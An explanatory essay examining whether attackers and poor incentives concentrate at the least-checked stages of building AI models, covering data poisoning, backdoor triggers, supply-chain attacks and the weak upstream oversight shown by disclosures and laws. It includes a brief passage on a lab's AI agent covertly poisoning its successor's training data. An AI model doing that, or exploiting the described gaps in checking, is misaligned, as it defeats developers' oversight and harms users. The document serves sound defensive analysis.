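# Do attackers and bad incentives concentrate at the least-watched stages of AI development?

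## What are the stages of building an AI model, and who can alter each?

Many people shape a large AI model before the public can use it. Website owners write the text it learns from, paid workers write and grade examples, and outside programmers maintain much of the software that trains it. The question is whether attacks and bad incentives concentrate at the least-checked stages rather than at the finished product. Answering it requires distinguishing what attackers could do, what they have done, and whether anyone would notice.

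A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them until the model predicts a large body of examples well, so whoever supplies or chooses the examples has some influence over the result. Tampering with a model through its examples is harder to find than tampering with ordinary software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that security tools can flag an altered line of code, while a bad training example leaves no obvious mark in the weights.

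"Upstream" means all the work of building a model before the finished version goes to release testing. "Downstream" means that testing, serving the model to users, and their use of it. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count 32 stages, from collecting data to retiring the model, with a new stage wherever different people gain access or a different object is exposed. Ten stages are enough for this section.

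### From web pages to a pretrained model

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that answers questions and writes code. It first gathers text, some from public archives and some with a crawler, a program that copies web pages.

Commercial developers describe their sources only in outline. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the web archive Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. It also lists private datasets from unnamed third parties, chats from users who allow it, printed texts and material that other models generated. Strangers can add to several of these sources. Anyone can post anonymously on GitHub or Reddit, and *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) argues that the volume of such text makes it hard to vet.

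Filtering comes next, and real numbers for it have to come from an open project. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Automatic rules on spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or about one document in 26. The team then scored the remaining documents with a small classifier, trained to give higher scores to text resembling four outside collections of answers and chats. The people who compiled those collections therefore had some influence, probably without knowing it, on what counted as good text.

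The company must now set the data mixture, meaning which sources to use and in what proportions. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best one. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix, academic PDFs about 14% and GitHub code about 7%. These proportions affect how often the model sees each document. The pool held 137 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of GitHub code and the mix held 409 billion, so the model saw that code about three times on average. The best-rated web pages could appear up to seven times.

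If someone plants the same page on thousands of sites, the copies are mostly reduced to one, but a page that scores well may get repeated.

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict this text. Pretraining and two shorter follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent training their larger model. One of the follow-on stages, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team labeled more than half of that material as synthetic, including reasoning text from other developers' models, such as Google's Gemini. Outsiders have no direct access while training runs, but engineers do because they control the training code and the saved copies of the weights.

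### From a pretrained model to a product

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, on smaller and more selected data, turns it into one.

Our company buys some of this data from data vendors, firms that sell labels, written examples, ratings or practice tasks made by paid workers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, workers from such vendors choose between model answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Evertz and colleagues note that developers now also widely use models to generate labels, which can look right but contain subtle errors.

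Developers use the purchased examples in two kinds of training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a "reward model" trained to imitate human rankings.

Batzolis and colleagues separate fine-tuning from training on preferences because different people can corrupt each. Someone who curates sample answers can slip in bad instructions, while someone who ranks answers can distort the rankings and, through them, the reward model. Finding no tampering in the sample answers is no evidence that the rankings are clean.

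Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it. They make an exception for user feedback, because attackers could coax a chatbot into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. Anthropic does train on some user feedback, so this route is more than hypothetical, though the company would still choose which feedback to use.

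The lab's own AI agents are a newer kind of insider. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data. In an earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model in that position could poison its successor's data. The model would have to add enough material to change the successor's goals, while making each example look innocent and keeping the total amount of suspicious material small. Anthropic saw essentially no sign of a motive to do this, but acknowledged that its automatic filters cover "much, but not all" of the training data.

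Outside software and downloaded models enter at nearly every step. The company did not write its training library, and it may borrow a model for filtering or grading. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* gives examples of the risks. An adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can change which tokens the model receives for a dangerous string. Some model repositories contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

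Then the company tests the finished model. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and also gave outside organisations unreleased models to evaluate. Some of those organisations receive versions with weaker protections against misuse for hacking, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has asked all of them to follow a list of recommended practices.

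After release, the company runs the model on its own or rented computers. It may first compress the weights to save money. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once compressed. Testers who examined only the full-precision version would miss the difference.

### Who can alter what

Batzolis and colleagues sort the people with access into outsiders, users, suppliers of software and hosting, and insiders such as annotators. The table uses roughly these groups for the imagined company and adds AI agents, which Banerjee and Aarne count among possible attackers. The right-hand column gives a typical arrangement, but labs differ and publish little about theirs.

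| Stage | Who can alter it | Who normally checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering text | Anyone with a website, code repository or forum account | Lab staff, mostly through automatic filters |
| Filtering | Lab staff; makers of outside classifiers and datasets | Other lab staff |
| Data mixture | Lab staff; AI agents working for the lab | Lab staff, using small trial models |
| Pretraining | Lab staff; library maintainers | Lab staff, who watch the model's error as it trains |
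| Buying human-made data | Paid annotators; vendors' employees | The vendor, then lab staff by sampling |
| Fine-tuning | Lab staff; vendors' employees; AI agents that write examples | Lab staff, by filters and sampling |
| Reinforcement learning | Annotators who rank answers; vendors that build tasks; users who send feedback | Lab staff |
| Software and downloaded models | Library maintainers; anyone who uploads to a sharing site | Site operators, other programmers, the lab's security staff |
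| Release testing | Lab staff; testing firms | Other lab teams, outside evaluators, sometimes regulators |
| Serving | Lab staff; hosting companies | Lab monitoring teams, customers, outside researchers, regulators |

Every row includes some checking by someone other than the person doing the work. But in the upper rows the checker usually works for the same company, and people with no stake in the model appear mainly towards the bottom.

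### What the attacks are called

Data poisoning is planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let their messages through. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), cites this as one of a few documented cases and calls poisoning difficult in the real world, because the attacker needs control over training. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning pretraining data relatively easy, because anyone can post text on the web.

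The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because posting the text is easy but getting it past the filters, into the training mixture and through to the intended effect is harder. Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe the method as "spray and pray". The cases that NIST lists also involve systems that kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could influence them without waiting for the next model.

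A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the standard example from earlier research, an image classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit sign when a stop sign has a yellow square on it. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this backdoor because none of its images would contain the yellow square that triggers it.

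Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the classifier misreads 180 of 200 stop signs with yellow squares, the rate is 90%. That figure means little without the share of plain stop signs that the classifier also misreads. Researchers also measure the rate only after the model has trained on the poisoned data. In most experiments they put that data into the training set themselves, so a high rate doesn't show how often a real attacker's data would get there.

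In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by compromising something the target gets from a supplier. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software, with the same name as a component of the training library PyTorch. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installation tool gave priority to the public index, so it could download the uploaded package instead of the real component.

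Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. For a web page, it might include the address, the date of the crawl and the filters the page passed. Investigators can use the record to trace suspicious behaviour to its source, if the record is accurate. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can tamper with provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can reveal sensitive facts about a developer's systems.

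### Theft and secret alteration

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping data and models from being stolen, from integrity, which means keeping them from being secretly altered. The difference matters here because most known incidents at AI developers are thefts, while most of the fear is about alteration. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working as before, whereas someone who alters the weights or the training data changes the model for every later user, possibly without taking anything.

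Money is probably one reason for the imbalance. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering with a model earns criminals little compared with stealing its weights, stealing data or demanding a ransom, and they expect states to be the most likely to try it. Another reason is that a successful alteration stays hidden, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that few exist.

A break-in to steal data can look the same as one to alter a model. The false "torchtriton" package was an alteration of software, but its purpose was theft. It collected user names, system settings and files from people's home directories and sent them elsewhere. A program with that much access to a developer's machine might also be able to change files there, including training data. An incident that investigators record as theft can therefore show that an attacker had the opportunity to alter a model, but separate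 evidence is needed to establish whether the attacker did so.

### Attackers and poor incentives

People can degrade training data without wanting the model to misbehave. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per answer might paste in a chatbot's output to save time, or a vendor might approve weak work because a deadline is close. Both gain by doing something other than what the lab paid for, and the lab may not notice.

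Careless work and deliberate attacks tend to look different in the data. Carelessness scatters errors widely, and a lab can find many of them by giving the same item to two workers and comparing the results. An attacker who wants a backdoor needs a consistent link between a trigger and a response, and will try to make everything else look excellent, so the attacker might pass a quality check that a careless worker fails. The problems can also combine, as when a hurried worker copies text from a web page that someone else has poisoned.

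Other problems are plain mistakes, with neither an attacker nor a bad incentive behind them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic asked one of its own Claude models to review an Anthropic risk report. The review's criticisms included that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Such a leak can inflate a model's test scores much as deliberate cheating would, so an investigator cannot tell from the scores alone which occurred.

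## Where is the effort to check AI systems spent?

Checking is heaviest around a model's release. Outsiders see little of how a company builds the model or of what happens once people are using it.

No single figure measures how much checking a stage gets. Three indirect measures are what developers disclose, what they commit to test, and what the law requires. But developers may run checks they don't disclose or skip tests they committed to, and legal requirements may not be enforced.

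### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they tell the public. A company earns a point for each question it answers in enough detail. Thirty-four questions concern upstream resources such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time.

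On average, companies earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the points for use. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, which raises the upstream average. Without IBM, the averages are about 21%, 42% and 46%. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each. The 2024 edition of the index used different questions, but the averages ranked in the same order, with 46% for upstream, 61% for the model and 65% for use.

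The scores for narrower topics are less tidy.

| Topic | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and subject mix | Upstream | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | Use | 25% |
| Computing power | Upstream | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | Use | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | Upstream | 31% |
| Risks and their evaluation | Model | 32% |
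| Monitoring after release | Use | 43% |
| Release process | Model | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | Use | 69% |
| Protections against misuse and attack in products | Use | 75% |

Release is well watched only in comparison with earlier stages. Many of the high scores come from documents that a company would publish at launch anyway, such as terms of use and lists of banned uses, which are poor evidence of checking. Companies did worse on the harder questions about testing. Only four of the 13 evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk evaluation.

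Two of the questions come close to measuring scrutiny, meaning checks by someone other than the person doing the work. One is whether the company names the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks, and five companies do. The other is whether a third party has direct access to the training data. IBM earned that point, Writer (which sells AI to businesses) may have, and the other eleven did not.

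Paid data work is harder to assess because it has no score of its own. Three of the 12 questions on acquiring data deal with it. They cover where new human-made data came from, what instructions the workers received, and how the company paid and protected them, but not whether anybody checked the work.

Poor disclosure about training data also makes later test results harder to interpret, even if the tests themselves get plenty of attention. No company revealed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model's abilities. Without that figure, outsiders can't rule out that leaked questions inflated a score.

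A low upstream score doesn't prove that a company neglects its data, since it could inspect every batch from a vendor and still score zero if it disclosed nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that competition discourages them from describing their computing power. A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many upstream points as the rest, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks.

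The scores are also getting old, since they describe models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Six of the 13 companies submitted no report, so the index team had to search for information on them.

### What developers commit to test

Many large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle the most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. The first element it lists is capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. These thresholds depend on what a trained model can do, so much of the testing can't happen until a model exists.

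The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a table of four such thresholds and the measures Anthropic plans for each. There are twelve measures, counting each separately listed one once and leaving out general aims. The table below sorts them by the part of the process they check.

| What the measure covers | Count | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model or its use | 7 | Classifiers that block dangerous requests; access controls for trusted users; outside and inside attempts to break the safeguards; extension of these protections to more uses; reports on models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring; alignment assessments; stronger internal attacks on the safeguards |
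| Building the model | 1 | Logging and analysis of all critical development work |
| Every stage | 3 | Existing security controls; research into much stronger security; risk reports with outside review |
| Neither | 1 | Advice to policymakers on biological and chemical threats |

The single upstream measure is Anthropic's plan to have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying conduct by insiders (people or AI systems), and training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for its models. Counting those three searches separately would raise the upstream figure to three, still under half the figure for the finished model. The count treats small and very large measures alike, and another reader might sort a few of them differently.

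The measures also differ in how firm they are. Anthropic already runs the classifiers and says it will maintain or improve them. It describes the logging as something to "achieve", and lists it under the threshold for AI that could automate AI research. The table draws partly on a separate roadmap, which Anthropic describes as containing public goals and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover earlier stages of development. They include reviewing code and dividing up access inside each company, so that an AI system has fewer chances to sabotage the training of its successors. They also include making a strong argument that nobody has trained a model with dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

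One company's table is a small sample, but the other two frameworks have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists four areas of severe risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All four concern what a trained model might do or help someone do. It has chapters on security, model reporting and outside experts but none on training data or suppliers, although the security chapter may contain rules about either.

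Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures during ordinary development too, before a model reaches any threshold. The framework therefore leaves out some of the company's work on early stages, and any count based on it would miss that work.

Outsiders play a limited part even in checking the finished model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, concludes that the company still relies largely on its own judgement and has little accountability to anyone else. For its research threshold, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside party review its risk report.

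Capability tests can also miss tampering. They measure how well a model can do something dangerous, but a backdoor need not make a model more capable, so a model with a backdoor could stay below every threshold.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive data requirements of the main laws on advanced models. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content, following a template from the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues note that this duty applies whether or not the model counts as a systemic risk.

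A developer can still leave the suppliers of private datasets anonymous, as Anthropic did in its summary for Claude Opus 5. Readers can learn from such a summary roughly where much of the data came from, but not whether anyone checked the data for tampering.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, written by 13 independent experts. Signatories agree to document how they obtained, selected and cleaned their training data, and to give regulators this information on request. The Code only encourages them to consider making the information public. For the most advanced models, signatories also agree to evaluate severe risks, bring in outside evaluators, protect the weights and report serious incidents. This makes the EU's demands more balanced than those in the company frameworks, although most of the detail about data goes to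 regulators, not the public.

By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the Code in full, and xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed and must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and Wan and colleagues say penalties would begin on 2 August 2026. They think the Act had little effect on the index's 2025 scores but expect the training summaries to improve later ones.

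The American state laws deal much less with data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as theft, so the law covers part of the building stage, but it doesn't require developers to disclose their training data or suppliers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

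The company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group on AI policy. This helps explain why the laws resemble the frameworks. The laws now influence the frameworks too, and OpenAI (2026) presents its latest framework as an explanation of how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. Both the commitments and the laws may pass over suppliers simply because the early frameworks did, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

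### What safety researchers study

Research papers also show where attention goes. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model then sorted these papers into eight topics based on their titles and abstracts.

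The companies' safety papers increasingly concerned testing and alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Few papers covered models in use. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Those percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which had nothing to do with safety. Safety papers of every kind made up about 16% of the companies' output. The 4% is still low, but it doesn't mean that 96% of safety research ignored real use.

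This finding suggests that researchers neglect what models do after release, which is evidence against the idea that downstream stages are well watched. It also fits the low transparency scores for usage data. But it doesn't show that the early stages get the attention that deployment lacks. Strauss and colleagues use "pre-deployment" to mean alignment and testing, which start once there is a model to adjust or examine, so the term doesn't cover studies of who supplied the data.

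None of the eight topics covers data sourcing or data vendors. Data poisoning shares a topic with privacy, surveillance and the theft of weights, so we can't tell from the published counts how many papers dealt with it. The nearest figure comes from a separate keyword search, in which copyright terms, including "dataset licensing" and "data attribution", matched about three university papers and two company papers. Terms for medicine matched about 62 papers and terms for misinformation about 61. The search would have missed papers that used other words, but it provides no evidence that many researchers were tracing where data came from.

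Published research is only a rough guide to how much checking is done. A paper on alignment may not involve a commercial model, and a company can monitor its users' conversations for misuse without publishing a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues stress that companies hold detailed logs of how people use their models and rarely let outsiders see them. Companies may therefore be monitoring use far more than their papers suggest.

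### Theft and tampering

Banerjee and Aarne argue that security work gives integrity too little attention compared with confidentiality. Their main comparison is with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND that describes who might try to steal a model's weights and how, and defines five levels of security for developers to aim for. They say integrity has no equivalent framework to map the threats, set levels of protection or give concrete guidance. They see less need for a framework on availability (keeping a service running), because an outage immediately costs a company money.

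RAND's security levels are now a common standard. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI able to automate research reach security roughly in line with the fourth level, which RAND designed to withstand most routine operations by leading state hackers. Policy writers have no comparable levels to cite for poisoned data.

The transparency index has the same gap. None of its 100 questions covers how a company prevents tampering with its weights or data. One covers measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights, and eight of the 13 companies earned the point for it.

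This claim may be too strong. Banerjee and Aarne argue for more work on integrity, and they base this on the lack of a framework rather than a survey of what developers do. Many defences also protect against both theft and tampering. Limiting access to the weights, for example, makes them harder to copy and to alter. In its recommendations, Anthropic mentions unauthorised modification alongside theft, and calls for controls that would bind even the chief executive. SB 53 also mentions modification.

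Integrity may be neglected compared with protection against theft, but developers were also slow to report on theft protection. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. At the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were protecting weights.

The claim is strongest for training data. Guarding a lab's computers doesn't stop the lab from collecting a poisoned web page. Weights are easier to protect because developers save copies throughout training and can compare them, but Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped such checks. This suspicion is hard to test from outside because the relevant records are private.

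### What the spending figures leave out

The spending figures that companies disclose don't separate checking from other work, which makes the comparison much harder. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM and Writer revealed what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for a small model: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer put its cost at $7 million to $8 million, most of it for computing.

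IBM's data processing probably includes some filtering, which is a kind of check, but the disclosure doesn't show how much of the $4 million went on looking for tampering, or whether IBM audited any suppliers. Neither company lists release testing as a separate cost. Ranking the stages by spending would require figures from the largest developers for the money, staff time and computing power used for checks at each stage, and those developers disclose no total cost in the index.

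### A ranking of the stages

The ranking below runs from most to least scrutiny. It combines the three measures by judgement, because there is no sensible way to add a transparency score to a legal duty.

| Rank | Stage | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release testing | The focus of the company frameworks and of several legal duties; five companies name outside evaluators | Fairly high |
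| 2 | Serving and use | Every company publishes rules on use, and laws require incident reports; few publish data on actual use | Moderate |
| 3 | Gathering and filtering text | The EU requires a public summary of sources; scores for disclosure are low | Moderate |
| 4 | Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Some laws and frameworks cover security of the weights; Anthropic plans to log development work | Low |
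| 5 | Choosing the data mixture; buying human-made data | At most two of the 13 companies disclose the subject mix; the laws above require no outside check of vendors | Low |

The finished model ranks above its ingredients on disclosure, commitments and law, so the gap between the first row and the last is probably real, even allowing for the overlap between commitments and law. Second place is less certain because it depends on what counts as checking how models are used. Companies publish many rules for use but little evidence of what people do with their models.

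The order of the last three rows could easily be wrong. It is based mostly on what outsiders can see, and a lab that audits its vendors every week could look the same from outside as one that never does. If labs put most of their private effort into checking purchased data, the bottom row would move up, perhaps above the row for web text.

The table omits outside software and downloaded models. The index includes a question about which models a company built on, but none about the software libraries it uses. The measures also miss a common kind of checking for open-source software, in which any programmer can read the code and report a fault. Some libraries get a lot of this checking and others almost none, so a single rank for all of them would mean little.

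## Why would an attacker choose a lightly watched stage, and why not?

Upstream stages get less outside checking than the finished model, but this affects where attacks happen only if attackers respond to it. The argument that they do has four premises.

1. Attackers compare different ways of reaching their goal.
2. Guarding one route makes it more expensive or less likely to work.
3. Attackers who find one route blocked try another instead of giving up.
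4. The least-watched route is then the best one left.

If all four premises hold, attacks should concentrate where few people are checking. Criminologists call this move to another target "displacement". The last premise is easy to overlook, but a stage can be lightly watched and still be a poor place to attack.

### A worked example

An attacker's expected gain is the value of success times the chance of succeeding unseen, minus the money, time and risk of punishment involved.

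Suppose an attacker can either plant poisoned text on the web or attack the released product, for instance with prompts that get past its safeguards. Successful poisoning is worth more because it would affect every user, but planted text rarely gets past the filters and works. Someone attacking the product can see at once whether a prompt worked and try again. The numbers below are invented.

| Attack | Value of success | Chance of succeeding unseen | Cost | Expected gain |
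|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 100 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Released product, at first | 20 | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Released product, after better guarding | 20 | 5% | 1 | 0 |

At first the attacker chooses the product, even though it is watched more closely. Once the company improves the product's defenses, web poisoning becomes the best choice, although nothing about the web data has changed.

The company is still better off on average. If the harm it suffers equals the value to the attacker, the expected harm per attempt falls from 6 to 2. One attempt in 50 now succeeds instead of three in ten, but each success does five times the damage, so a company that only counted successful attacks would overestimate its improvement.

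Small changes to the numbers give a different result. If poisoning cost 2 instead of 1, its gain would be 0 and the attacker would have no reason to try either route.

The result also depends on how much the attacker values a successful poisoning. If the other numbers stay the same, an attacker who values it below 50 gives up once the product is well guarded, because poisoning doesn't cover its cost. An attacker who values it above 300 was already better off poisoning before the company did anything. Only attackers between those two figures move from the product to the web.

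### Weak links among suppliers

A lab takes data and software from many suppliers, and one bad supplier can affect the whole model. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian distinguishes three types of shared defence. Safety can depend on the sum of everyone's effort (total effort), on the least effort anyone makes (weakest link), or on the greatest effort anyone makes (best shot).

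*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) uses a medieval city to illustrate three ways a defense can depend on individual effort. If each family guards its own stretch of wall during a siege, the laziest family determines whether the city falls. If two champions settle the dispute in single combat, only the best knight matters. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort counts.

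Building a model seems to involve weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort problems. Supply is a weakest-link problem because poisoned data can enter through the least careful supplier. Filtering is closer to best shot, because one good filter in a series can stop a bad document that the others miss. Testing is closer to total effort, because more testers tend to find more faults. A careless supplier therefore does the most harm where the lab does little checking of its own.

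Varian assumes that each party gets some value if the system works and bears the cost of its own effort. It chooses the effort that maximises the probability of success times that value, minus that cost. In a weakest-link system, effort above the lowest level any party chooses is wasted. Suppose one data vendor would take 8 units of care if the others did the same, but a second would never take more than 3. The first has no reason to go above 3, because the extra care would gain it nothing.

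In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. Adding suppliers makes such a system less reliable, because each new one might be the least careful yet. A total-effort system becomes more reliable as people are added. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. By the same reasoning, a lab might do better with fewer suppliers and more people checking what those suppliers send.

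Systems are also more likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. Anderson and Moore give the example of card fraud, where American banks had to refund a disputed payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally avoid refunds by blaming the customer. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless. A data vendor may be in a similar position, since the lab and its users bear most of the harm from a poisoned model.

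This helps predict where a defence will be weak, but not whether anyone will attack it. Varian's main model contains no attacker, only a chance that the system fails. When he adds one, the outcome depends on which side has the lower cost relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker does, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks continue.

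Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) analyse the closest formal version of the concentration argument, the "weakest target" game, in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*. In this game, the attack harms only the least protected participants. The stages of building a model all contribute to the same product, so an attack on the least protected stage doesn't spare the others.

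Grossklags and colleagues also separate protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, from self-insurance, which reduces the loss if it does. Backups are their standard example of self-insurance. A lab that keeps clean copies of its data and weights can make tampering less valuable without watching any stage more closely, as long as it eventually notices the tampering.

### Why most weak targets are left alone

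Attackers don't always exploit the weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which about 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year.

Their explanation is that most online criminals attack people in bulk and can't tell in advance who is vulnerable, so an attack has to pay on average across everyone it targets, including the failures.

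Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If that account holds $100 and 100 attackers have the same idea, each makes an average of $1 per million people. The person with the weak password is safe because too few others have made the same mistake for the attack to be worthwhile.

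Florêncio and Herley give five reasons why an attack may not be profitable: it works on too few people, the typical victim has too little to take, other attackers target the same victims, an easier attack exists, or someone such as a bank catches the fraud later. Most of these could apply to poisoning. Planted text might reach few models, an attacker who wants forbidden answers can probably get them more easily with clever prompts, and a lab might catch the effects in testing. Competition is probably less of a problem, since two attackers can put different backdoors in the same model without sharing the proceeds.

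*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of a software attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Here too, criminals have therefore concentrated on popular targets, even though little-used programs are less well protected. This is direct evidence against the idea that the least-guarded target is usually the best one left.

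AI could weaken the protection that obscurity gives. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can find simple flaws in thousands of little-used programs and work out what each victim's files are worth. They tested part of this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard scanning tool. Using the model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so each extra password had to be worth at least 40 cents to justify the expense. Models have become much cheaper and more capable since then, so a small supplier has less reason to think it is too obscure to attack.

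Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their argument leaves out attackers who want something other than money, persistent groups like those run by states, and anyone who is after a particular victim. An attacker with one chosen victim looks for that victim's weakest link, meaning the method with the best chance of success for its cost.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that targeted attacks are profitable only if a few victims hold most of the value and the attacker can tell which ones they are. The leading AI developers are obvious targets because they are few, famous and valuable, and so meet both conditions.

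AI labs' smaller suppliers are harder to pick out. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker for whom one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and who needs one attack in 20 to pay. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Being on a list of a lab's suppliers would be such a sign. Publishing the list would help outsiders check the lab's data, but it would also show attackers which suppliers to target.

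Attackers may also not know how closely a stage is checked. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping data filters secret, because an attacker who doesn't know how a filter works will find it harder to write poisoned text that gets past it. An outsider without that knowledge can't choose a stage for its weak filters, although posting text on the web may still appeal because it takes little effort.

The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that ordinary criminals will search obscure suppliers for a way to poison a model, but it applies much less to a state that has already chosen a lab to target.

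### Whether offenders move when a target is guarded

The best evidence on displacement comes from ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention to see whether crime moved elsewhere afterwards. Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for instance with better locks.

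The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes a review of more than 200 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, 102 of which gave some information about displacement, the shift of crime to other targets. Those 102 contained 574 observations, since one project could affect several places or types of crime. Two reviewers independently assessed each observation for evidence "consistent with" displacement or its opposite, a fall in crime among targets that the project had not protected. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite in 27%. The Center advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide.

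These percentages count how often each effect appeared, not how large it was. In the thirteen studies with enough data to estimate size, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved. Crime prevention therefore usually left a net benefit even when some offenders moved.

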